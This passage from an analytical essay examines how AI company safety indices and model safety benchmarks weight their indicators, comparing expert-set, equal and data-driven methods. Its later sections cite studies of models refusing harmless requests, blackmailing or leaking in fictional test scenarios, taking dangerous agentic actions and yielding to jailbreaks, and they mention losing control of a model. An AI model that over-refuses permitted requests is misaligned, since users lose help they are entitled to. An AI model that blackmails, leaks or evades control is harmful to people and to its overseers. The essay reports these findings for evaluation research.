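| Risk Assessment | 6 | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 16.7% | 24.3% |
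| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 16.7% | 27.0% |

The last column illustrates grouping and doesn't describe how the institute grades, since its reviewers follow no fixed rule for weighting indicators. Existential Safety counts as much as Information Sharing when domains are weighted equally, but only two fifths as much when indicators are weighted equally.

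Neither column is obviously fairer. One of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. If all 37 indicators had equal weight, answering the survey would count as much as having a credible strategy for preventing an existential catastrophe, which seems absurd. Weighting domains equally avoids this, but then a domain's weight doesn't depend on how much it contains. When the institute added safety incidents and military use to Current Harms, the domain still made up a sixth of the total, but that sixth now covered nine indicators instead of seven. If reviewers counted the indicators in a domain equally, user privacy would have dropped from 2.4% of the index to 1.9%, without anyone deciding that privacy had become less important.

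Equal weights can also be applied at a level between domains and indicators. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns a company's legal structure. Whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the whole index if the four indicators counted equally within their domain, but 8.3% if whistleblowing and legal structure each counted for half of the domain.

### One hundred points for transparency

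Stanford's index gives each indicator equal weight. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators fall into three domains that follow the supply chain: 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Because the domains are nearly the same size, giving them exactly equal weight would change the scores little.

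Wan and colleagues divide the three domains into 19 subdomains of very unequal weight, with between 2 and 12 indicators each. Training data acquisition is worth 12 points, computing power 9, model risks 5, and accountability (which includes whistleblower protection) 3. If the subdomains were weighted equally, each would count for 5.3%, so the weight of data acquisition would fall by more than half and that of accountability would rise by three quarters.

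These differences in size arose because a yes-or-no indicator can't record partial disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues therefore broke complicated subjects into smaller pieces and scored each piece separately. This makes the scoring more reliable, but it also gives complicated subjects more weight, even when they are no more important than simpler ones.

Revising the indicators has changed how much weight the index gives some subjects, though each indicator is still worth one point. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept 9 unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. The first two editions had separate indicators for data workers' wages, location and labour protections. The new edition covers all three in one indicator, so together they count for one point instead of three. It also merges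 the subdomains on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, reducing their combined 12 indicators to 5. Wan and colleagues had sensible reasons for such changes, including removing points for disclosures that had turned out to be useless. But a reader who relies on the index to learn about risks now has one that gives the subject less than half its former weight.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer revealed how much computing power and energy it had used for training. But only nine indicators were unchanged, so part of the fall must be due to the new and stricter questions.

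The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI in the 2025 edition hardly depends on weights. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI earned except two, one for rewarding people who report flaws and one for the policy on keeping and deleting data. It also earned points that OpenAI did not. OpenAI could score higher only if those two points counted for more than everything that Anthropic alone disclosed.

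According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an advisory board helps decide how to compute and present the scores. Its five members include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political philosopher Danielle Allen. So although the index simply counts items with equal weight, a small group has a say in which items it counts.

### Google or Microsoft

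In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and mark AI-generated images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what 16 companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. One commitment produced two indicators and another seven.

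Wang and colleagues' main ranking gives every indicator the same weight. Google meets 23 of the 30 indicators, or 77%, and Microsoft meets 22, or 73%. The researchers also report each company's average over the eight commitments, which gives every commitment the same weight. Microsoft leads Google on that measure, 74% to 72%.

The two companies differ by one indicator on each of five commitments. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points an indicator adds when all commitments have equal weight. When all indicators have equal weight instead, each adds 3.3 percentage points.

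| Commitment | Google | Microsoft | Worth of one indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models by simulated attack | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4.2 |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1.8 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3.1 |
| Protecting models from theft | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4.2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 6.3 |

Google leads on three commitments and Microsoft on two. If every indicator has equal weight, Google wins by one indicator. If every commitment has equal weight, Microsoft wins, because its two leads add up to 10.4 points and Google's three add up to 9.1. Most of the difference comes from the commitment on rewards for reporting flaws, where one indicator is worth three and a half times as much as one in public reporting.

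Neither method is clearly right. Public reporting has seven indicators because the White House happened to list seven things for companies to report, and it seems odd for a ranking to depend on how a three-page document was drafted. But the division into eight commitments comes from the same document. OpenAI and Anthropic come first and second under both methods. Wang and colleagues published every score with its justification, so readers can do both calculations.

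### A default, but not a neutral one

Decancq and Lugo conclude that an index builder cannot be agnostic about weights, because equal weights imply particular trade-offs, as any weights do. Equal weights are still a defensible default for a publisher who has no evidence that one domain matters more than another, who grouped the indicators for reasons unrelated to the scores, and who tells readers whether groups or indicators are weighted equally. They don't support a lead that disappears when indicators are weighted equally instead of groups, as Google's does.

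The default of equal weights also stops applying once the publisher has reason to think some domains matter more than others, and publishers of AI safety indices may already have such reasons. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judge which items matter most within a domain. If they can compare the importance of a bug bounty with that of a controlled trial of whether AI helps someone cause harm, they almost certainly have an opinion on whether existential safety matters more than information sharing.

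## Weights set by experts

Reviewers who think existential safety matters more than information sharing still have to decide how much more. Builders of economic and environmental indices have collected such judgements for decades, and Saisana and Tarantola (2002) compare their methods in *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development*. They recommend asking experts to weight indicators that mean little to anyone else. An ordinary citizen may have a sense of how much cleaner air matters, but probably not of whether nitrogen oxides matter more than sulphur dioxide. AI safety has many indicators that are similarly technical. For example, one in the AI Safety Index concerns how openly a company describes its methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities during tests, and few people outside the field could say how much weight it should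 get.

### Sharing out 100 points

The simplest method is budget allocation. The builder chooses a group of experts and gives each of them, say, 100 points to divide among the indicators, with more points for the more important ones. An indicator's weight is its average share of the points. The builder can repeat the exercise until the experts' answers converge. Saisana and Tarantola advise against using the method for more than about ten indicators, because dividing points among too many strains the experts. It would therefore suit the six domains of the AI Safety Index but not its 37 indicators.

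In 1991, 400 German experts divided a budget among several indicators of air pollution. Some worked in industry and others in the environmental sector, yet their allocations were very consistent.

Experts agreed much less about the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations used to compare countries in 2001. Its eight indicators include patents, internet hosts and years of schooling. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed two groups of 22 informed people and obtained 39 sets of weights, some by budget allocation and some by comparing indicators in pairs. Equal weights would have given each indicator 12.5%. The weight on technology exports ranged from 3% to 44.5%, and the weight on electricity consumption from 0% to 41.8%. Some countries still kept their order. Sweden always ranked above Norway, for example, but it ranked above the United States about half the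 time.

Part of this spread may come from the method. Of the 39 sets of weights, 21 consist of round numbers, as one would expect when people hand out points. None of these 21 gives any indicator more than 33%, while eight of the other 18 do.

Whether experts can agree on weights probably depends on the subject. Saisana and Tarantola note that experts in some fields, possibly including air pollution, agree on how much each physical indicator contributes to the overall problem. But there is no scientific way to decide how many patents are worth a year of schooling.

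Averaging can also produce weights that nobody supports. If one expert gives existential safety 60 points and current harms 10, and another does the reverse, the average is 35 for each, which looks like the view of a moderate panel.

### Comparing indicators two at a time

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty proposed in the 1970s, replaces the budget with pairwise comparisons. For each pair of indicators, an expert decides which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (nine times as important). The comparisons in the table come from an example by Saisana and Tarantola, with AI indicators substituted for illustration. The 3 in the first row means the expert considers outside testing three times as important as watermarking.

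| | Outside testing | Watermarking | Whistleblower protection | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| Watermarking | 1/3 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.48 |

To get the weights, one multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root, and divides it by the sum of the three roots. (For larger tables, Saaty's method uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the same answer when there are three indicators.)

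This expert was slightly inconsistent. The expert rated whistleblower protection five times as important as watermarking, and outside testing three times as important as watermarking. Those ratings imply that whistleblower protection is 5/3 times as important as outside testing, but the expert rated the two equal. Saaty's check uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of indicators, n, when the comparisons are perfectly consistent and is higher when they aren't. Here n is 3 and λ is 3.029.

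inconsistency ratio = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] ÷ 0.58 = 0.0145 ÷ 0.58 = 0.025

The 0.58 is the average value of the bracketed term when someone compares three indicators at random. Saaty's rule of thumb accepts ratios below 0.1. An expert who rated A five times as important as B, B three times as important as C, and then C three times as important as A would get about 1.6, which is less consistent than random answers are on average.

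A low consistency ratio shows only that an expert's answers agree with each other. An expert who rated watermarking nine times as important as each other item, and rated the other items equally important, would get a perfect score.

Researchers in Finland used pairwise comparisons to set the weights for an Index of Environmental Friendliness. They asked 52 representatives of groups with a stake in environmental decisions to compare 11 problems two at a time, which takes 55 comparisons. The greenhouse effect received a weight of 15.6, and eutrophication, the over-fertilising of lakes and seas, received 5.8. Some respondents gave highly inconsistent answers, which an interactive survey could have prevented. The AI Safety Index would need 15 comparisons for its domains and 666 for its indicators, or fewer if experts compared indicators only within groups.

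### Letting experts reconsider

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, giving their reasons. Between rounds, they read the other experts' reasons and may change their answers. This can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts ranked risks rather than companies, but an index builder could base weights on the results. Each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked any given risk. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8%, followed by power centralisation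 at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%.

The ranking also depends on which question experts were asked. Unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it ranked eighth among top concerns and twentieth by rated severity. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could pick any risk as a top concern, so some of the difference may come from fears about unfamiliar subjects. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale did not fully capture what experts cared about.

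### SaferAI's published weights

SaferAI used none of these procedures. Its researchers set the weights themselves. Each of the four equal dimensions has weighted parts.

| Dimension | Parts, with their share of the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, modelling how risks lead to harm 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into thresholds 65% |
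| Risk treatment | Mitigation measures 50%, continuous monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

Most parts of the index are divided further, so a criterion's weight in the whole index is the product of the weights at each level. For example, whether staff feel free to speak up makes up a third of culture, culture makes up a tenth of governance, and governance makes up a quarter of the total, so staff's freedom to speak up counts for about 0.8% of the index. "Assurance processes", which include safeguards against a model that pursues goals of its own, count for 3.75%. A reader who worries mainly about loss of control may find that low.

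Stelling and colleagues justify their criteria better than their weights. They take the criteria from established risk management and note that many of the practices had broad support in an earlier survey of experts. They base the weights only on their own view of each criterion's importance, which explains why the weights are unequal but not why, for example, thresholds get 65% and tolerance 35%.

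Some of the weights barely help to separate the companies. For example, looking for unknown risks makes up 5% of the index, but no company scored above 10% for it.

### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

The Future of Life Institute leaves the weights within a domain to its reviewers, who emphasise whatever they "deemed most critical" when they choose a grade.

A good argument for this discretion is that reviewers can consider how one company policy affects another. In the index, Meta gets credit for a reasonable whistleblowing policy but is faulted for undermining it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. A formula with fixed weights would give the policy the same points whatever happened to people who used it, while a reviewer can decide that the agreement makes the policy nearly worthless.

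The drawback is that nobody can reconstruct the weights. Estimating them would require each reviewer's grades, along with their opinion of every company on every indicator. The institute withholds the grades, and the reviewers never had to record their opinions on individual indicators.

An average grade can hide how reviewers weighted the items. Suppose a company has an excellent whistleblowing policy, worth a 4, and a poor legal structure, worth a 0. Two reviewers who weight them equally both give 2.0, a C. If one reviewer puts three quarters of the weight on the policy and the other puts three quarters on the legal structure, they give 3.0 and 1.0, and the average is still a C. The average would also be a C if both looked only at the policy and considered it mediocre. The reviewers' written comments may suggest which items they cared about, but not how much each one counted.

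Reviewers grade only the domains they know, so each reviewer's influence on the index also depends on how many others grade the same domain. If three reviewers grade a domain, each controls a third of its score and therefore an eighteenth of the index, compared with a thirty-sixth of the index if six reviewers grade it.

The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that there is an "inherent tension" between letting them choose what to emphasise and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains. The same tension exists between editions. A company's grade may fall because its practices got worse, or because the reviewers started to care more about something it was already bad at.

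### Meta and Google DeepMind

The domain scores help show how much of the indices' disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind comes from weights and how much from what each index covers. The table gives SaferAI's scores.

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |
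| Overall | 21% | 20% |

A small change in weights can reverse the order here. Google DeepMind moves ahead if risk treatment counts for more than about 32% and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Someone who thinks reducing risks matters more than describing them could easily choose such a weight.

In the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so no change to the domain weights could put Meta ahead. The index's ranking differs from SaferAI's mostly because the two cover different subjects. Google DeepMind has a C in Safety Frameworks and Meta has a C-, and that domain accounts for at most about 0.1 of the 0.69 points between their overall scores. The rest comes from subjects that SaferAI leaves out, such as safety benchmarks and whether outsiders test a company's models.

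The Safety Frameworks domain comes closest to a fair test of the weights, because its reviewers use SaferAI's indicators. The reviewers rate Google DeepMind slightly above Meta, while SaferAI rates Meta slightly higher. This difference could come from different implicit weights, different opinions of the same text, or the institute's use of later evidence, such as Google DeepMind's updated framework, which covers manipulation and misalignment.

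The gap is much larger in AI Lab Watch, where Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Stein-Perlman (2025) is worried about future AI causing an existential catastrophe and built the scorecard from actions that companies could take to prevent one. One category is planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon, on which Google DeepMind scored 26% and Meta 0%. Stein-Perlman weighted both the categories and the criteria within them by their current importance. The same concern determined what the scorecard covered and how much each item counted. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mainly a collection of information.

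### Forecasts and values

Whether experts should choose the weights depends on what a weight contains. If the purpose of an index is to show how well companies prevent harm, then the weight of a domain should be proportional to

the sum, over all harms, of (how much one more point in the domain lowers the harm's probability) × (how bad the harm would be)

The first factor is a forecast, and people who study AI systems should be better at it than people who don't. The second is partly a forecast too, because it includes how many people a harm would kill or impoverish. But it also requires comparing different kinds of harm, and harms to different people at different times, and knowing how language models work doesn't give anyone special authority on those comparisons.

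People who accept the same forecasts can still disagree about the weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that one more point for privacy lowers the chance of a huge data leak by 10 percentage points, and one more point for biological safeguards lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.01 percentage points. Someone who considers the pandemic 10,000 times as bad as the leak should give biological safeguards ten times the weight of privacy, while someone who considers it 100 times as bad should give them a tenth of the weight of privacy. Likewise, a reader who cares as much about future generations as about people alive now will put much more weight on preventing extinction than a reader who cares mostly about the living.

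Readers can't tell from a panel's weights whether they reflect beliefs about how well safeguards work or about how bad the harm would be. An expert who thinks the safeguards are ten times as effective gives the same weight as one who thinks a pandemic is ten times as bad. If the first expert is wrong, evidence might correct the mistake, but evidence about AI won't change the second expert's mind.

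Forecasts about AI are also rough. The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Saeri and colleagues describe the panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a tenfold error in a probability produces a tenfold error in the weight.

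Even a question that sounds like a forecast can involve value judgements. The panel estimated the severity of harms on a scale where "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Treating these as equal values a death at $100,000. A lower level, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale from existing ones and warn that its thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest, for instance, that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. An expert on cyberattacks can estimate the losses from an attack but is no better placed than anyone else to decide how many dollars are as bad as a death.

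An index builder who turned the panel's answers into weights would have to make another value judgement, about how much preventing catastrophes matters compared with preventing more moderate harms. Experts gave almost the same average severity to AI systems with dangerous capabilities (3.49 out of 5) and to false information (3.44), so weights based on severity would be nearly equal. But they put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, so weights based on those figures would give dangerous capabilities about 1.7 times the weight of false information.

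### Which experts

Disagreement among experts weakens the case for letting them set the weights. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas are also the least concerned about catastrophe.

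The survey's correlation between knowledge of AI safety and worry about it has two possible explanations. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, in which case an index's weights should reflect specialists' views. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it, in which case choosing specialists to set the weights decides much of the result in advance. Both are probably true to some extent, and the correlation cannot show how much each contributes.

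The question matters for the AI Safety Index because most of its reviewers specialise in AI safety and governance. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and another, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers know the evidence well, but randomly chosen machine-learning researchers would probably put less weight on existential safety.

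Surveys that compare experts with the public usually define experts more broadly, and these experts tend to be less worried. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI, and it released the comparison in April 2025. According to Loakman and Lin's summary in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the experts were significantly more optimistic about AI's effects, particularly on medical care, education and the economy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another comparison, in which American voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more harmful than AI experts did, though both groups favoured regulation.

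The weights experts would give an index depend on which experts are asked. Compared with the public, AI researchers in general might put less weight on large-scale risks, while a panel of safety specialists might put more.

Some disagreements between experts and the public are mostly about values. Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mainly in Europe. 31% of the practitioners and 4% of the public supported allowing companies to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. They recruited people through email lists, social media and a survey exchange, so the percentages don't represent either group as a whole, but the gap is large. Practitioners may know more about how hard it is to obtain licences. They also have more to gain, because faster research can advance their careers, while many other people worry that AI will replace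 them. None of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index concerns copyright. Many people would agree that copyright isn't a safety issue, but leaving it out is also a decision about whose interests the index protects.

The Delphi panel judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. Most of these people are not experts, but their vulnerability is a reason to give them a say in how the harms compare.

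### Dividing the work

An index can use experts for the forecasts without letting them decide everything else. Eco-indicator 99, a Dutch method for comparing the environmental damage from materials and industrial processes, comes close to this. It first uses scientific models to estimate damage in three categories: years of healthy life lost, species lost from an area, and the depletion of minerals and fossil fuels. It applies weights only afterwards, to compare the categories. The developers believed that these weights should represent the views of society or of a group of stakeholders, but they settled on expert judgement. Human health and ecosystems received almost equal weights, and resources half as much. The weights still differed significantly between people with different cultural perspectives.

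A company index could ask its experts how much a better grade in each domain would reduce each kind of harm, and ask other people how bad those harms are. Estimating the reductions would be much harder than it was for Eco-indicator 99, which could rely on models of how pollution causes disease. Nobody has a comparable model of how much a whistleblowing policy lowers the chance that a company loses control of an AI system. Experts would have to guess, as they already do when they grade, but they would have to write their guesses down, so other experts could dispute them.

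## Weights calculated from the data

An index builder who doesn't want to rely on anyone's guesses can calculate the weights from the scores. Hume's objection, that facts about how things are don't settle what matters, applies to every such method. Decancq and Lugo quote the economist Andrea Brandolini, who warned against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task". One defence is that each formula can be used to answer some other question, which may be worth asking, though whether this defence works depends on the formula.

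### Principal components

Principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson described in 1901, finds the combination of indicators that varies most across the companies or countries in the data. The builder first rescales every indicator to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If z₁ to zₚ are the rescaled indicators, the first principal component is

a₁z₁ + … + aₚzₚ, where a₁² + … + aₚ² = 1

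with the coefficients that give this sum the largest possible variance. (They form the leading eigenvector of the table of correlations, and its eigenvalue divided by p is the share of the total variance that the component explains.) Dividing each coefficient by the sum of all of them turns them into weights.

Suppose an index of AI models has three indicators. Two are refusal rates on different sets of harmful requests, and they correlate at 0.8. The third measures how well a model protects personal data and correlates at 0.2 with each refusal rate. The coefficients are then 0.67, 0.67 and 0.30, so the weights are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. The component explains 63% of the variance.

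Decancq and Lugo report that builders often choose this method because they worry about double counting, but in the example it makes double counting worse. The two refusal rates measure nearly the same thing. They would have 67% of the weight if all three indicators counted equally, and the first component gives them 82%. A builder who wanted refusals to count once would group the two rates and give the group half the weight.

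Principal component analysis is better suited to finding groups of indicators that carry the same information than to setting weights. Saisana and Tarantola describe a Japanese index of science and technology whose builders used it to cluster indicators, and a European index of the internal market whose builders used it to set the weights. Correlations can help to show which indicators overlap, but setting weights this way assumes that an indicator matters more when it moves together with the others, which is hard to justify. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs such as heart rate and breathing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as a composite whose parts need not correlate. A baby's breathing would matter just as much if it were unrelated to the other four signs.

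### Whether safety scores measure capability

The method has another problem when the indicators are tests of AI models. If safety scores mostly rise with a model's general capability, the first component will largely measure capability, and the index will rank the most capable models as the safest.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this with 26 chat models. Their capability score was the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance, of the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, reversing scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The table gives some of their results.

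| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
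| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as well as a typical capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress, and recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

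A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, even if it improved only because its developer made it bigger. But the bigger model probably also knows more about biological weapons, which an index full of tests like TruthfulQA wouldn't measure.

The models in that study are now old, and later results are more mixed. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

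A test of bias can end up measuring reasoning. In one example from the BBQ benchmark, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

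In tests of what models do, rather than what they know, safety is mostly only weakly linked to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models working as agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives, scored 15 recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 did 0.71 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points worse on avoiding harm.

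In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with how often the models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models, but −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40. The correlation between knowledge scores and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the set grew from 21 models to 41. These estimates are uncertain enough that the changes could be due to chance.

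The first component of a set of safety tests may be caution rather than capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected results for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for the traits that best explained the results for 134 of those models. A single trait explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones that looked harmful, with correlations of around −0.7.

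That correlation would ruin a model index with statistical weights. Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. When two indicators correlate negatively, their first component always gives them coefficients of equal size and opposite sign:

0.71 × refusals − 0.71 × harmless answers

With a correlation of −0.7, this component explains 85% of the variance, so it is an excellent summary by that measure. But it would also raise a model's score for refusing harmless requests. Any sensible builder would see the minus sign and discard the result, because they already believe that answering harmless requests is good. That belief is a value judgement and does not come from the correlation.

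The component therefore rewards different qualities depending on which tests the builder included. A set with many question-and-answer tests will favour capable models, and a set with many refusal tests will favour strict ones. The way answers are marked can also matter. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used an AI model to mark the answers than if both were presented as measuring the same thing.

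Principal component weights depend on the correlations between scores, and company indices cover too few companies to estimate those correlations reliably, so the weights would reflect chance correlations. In early results for seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour in records of agents' actions and avoiding harmful tasks, which looked like a strong trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. If two domains of the AI Safety Index were unrelated and their scores were normally distributed, the scores of its nine companies would still have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in six.

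### Weights from how common a failing is

Frequency weights depend on how many people or companies fall short in each domain. Researchers who measure poverty usually give more weight to the rarer shortfalls. In 1988, Meghnad Desai and Anup Shah proposed making each domain's weight proportional to 1 − f, where f is the share of the population that falls short in it. Andrea Cerioli and Sergio Zani proposed in 1990 to make the weight proportional to the logarithm of 1/f. The table applies both rules to three safeguards at ten invented AI companies.

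| Safeguard | Companies without it | Weight from 1 − f | Weight from log(1/f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 1 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Whistleblowing policy | 5 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Tested plan for regaining control of a model | 9 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

These rules are based on the idea that people feel more deprived when they lack something most others have. In a country where nearly every household has a refrigerator and few have a tumble dryer, lacking a refrigerator is a stronger sign of poverty than lacking a dryer. The rules also keep luxuries from distorting the index. Almost nobody has caviar for breakfast, so going without it gets almost no weight.

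This is a plausible way to measure how deprived people feel, though Decancq and Lugo report that Brandolini tried frequency weights on Italian data and found the results rather unstable. The reasoning doesn't hold for AI safety, because a company with no plan for regaining control is no safer for the public when its competitors have no plan either. Yet the formula gives the least weight to the safeguard that the industry neglects most, as if it were a luxury.

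Under the 1 − f rule, naming the supplier of computing power would have a weight proportional to 0.69 in Stanford's 2025 transparency index, because 9 of 13 companies did so. Disclosing how far training data overlaps with the tests would have no weight, because no company did so. The first company to disclose its overlap would therefore gain nothing until the builder recalculated the weights. Companies could also reduce the weight of an inconvenient safeguard by abandoning it together.

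A builder could reverse the formula and give the most weight to rare achievements. This would help separate the leaders from the rest, but it would also reward a company for anything that no competitor does, however trivial.

Frequency weights show where a company falls below the normal practice of its industry, which might be useful to a regulator looking for laggards. They are a poor guide to danger when normal practice is itself inadequate, and in the AI Safety Index even the leading company gets a C+.

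### Letting each company make its best case

The benefit-of-the-doubt method gives up on common weights. Each country or company gets the weights that make it look best. If yᵢⱼ is the score of company j on indicator i, the company's result is the solution to a small optimisation problem:

score of j = the largest possible w₁y₁ⱼ + … + wₘyₘⱼ

as long as no weight is negative and no company in the comparison would score more than 1 with the same weights. The problem is solved afresh for every company. A score of 1 means that the company can find weights under which nobody beats it. The units don't matter, because doubling an indicator's scale simply halves its weight, so the builder can skip normalisation.

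Take three invented companies with grades for outside testing and whistleblower protection.

| Company | Outside testing | Whistleblower protection | Plain average | Benefit-of-the-doubt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.92 |

With weights of 0.25 for outside testing and zero for whistleblower protection, Company A scores 4 × 0.25 = 1. Company C's highest possible score is 0.92, with weights of 0.25 and 0.17, which give each of the other two companies a score of 1. Company A therefore ties for first place despite scoring zero on whistleblower protection, and finishes ahead of Company C, which has the same average.

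The case for the method comes from European politics. European Union member states have different priorities and could hardly agree on one set of weights for an area such as social policy. If a country still comes out behind with the weights that suit it best, the choice of weights isn't the reason.

*Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis* (Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues, working paper 2006, journal version 2008) applied the method to the Technology Achievement Index. The United Nations had given the index's eight indicators equal weights. When each country's weights could be chosen freely, eight of the 23 countries scored 1, and 63.5% of all the weights were zero. Singapore, tenth in the United Nations' ranking, reached 1 by drawing 85% of its score from technology exports.

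To rule out such extremes, Cherchye and colleagues limited the share of a country's score that could come from each indicator. They used the lowest and highest of 21 experts' budget allocations as the minimum and maximum shares, for example 5% and 20% for patents. None of the experts had proposed equal weights. Only Finland, the United States, Sweden and Japan still scored 1. South Korea dropped to 0.625 and Singapore to 0.143, the lowest score of all.

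Cherchye and colleagues attribute much of Singapore's fall from its original position to their use of raw figures for telephones and electricity, where the United Nations had used logarithms. But in their own later tests, bringing back the logarithms made hardly any difference to Singapore. The minimum share for patents is a likelier cause. Since no country may score above 1, the contribution of an indicator to a country's score can't exceed the country's level as a fraction of the leader's. It follows that

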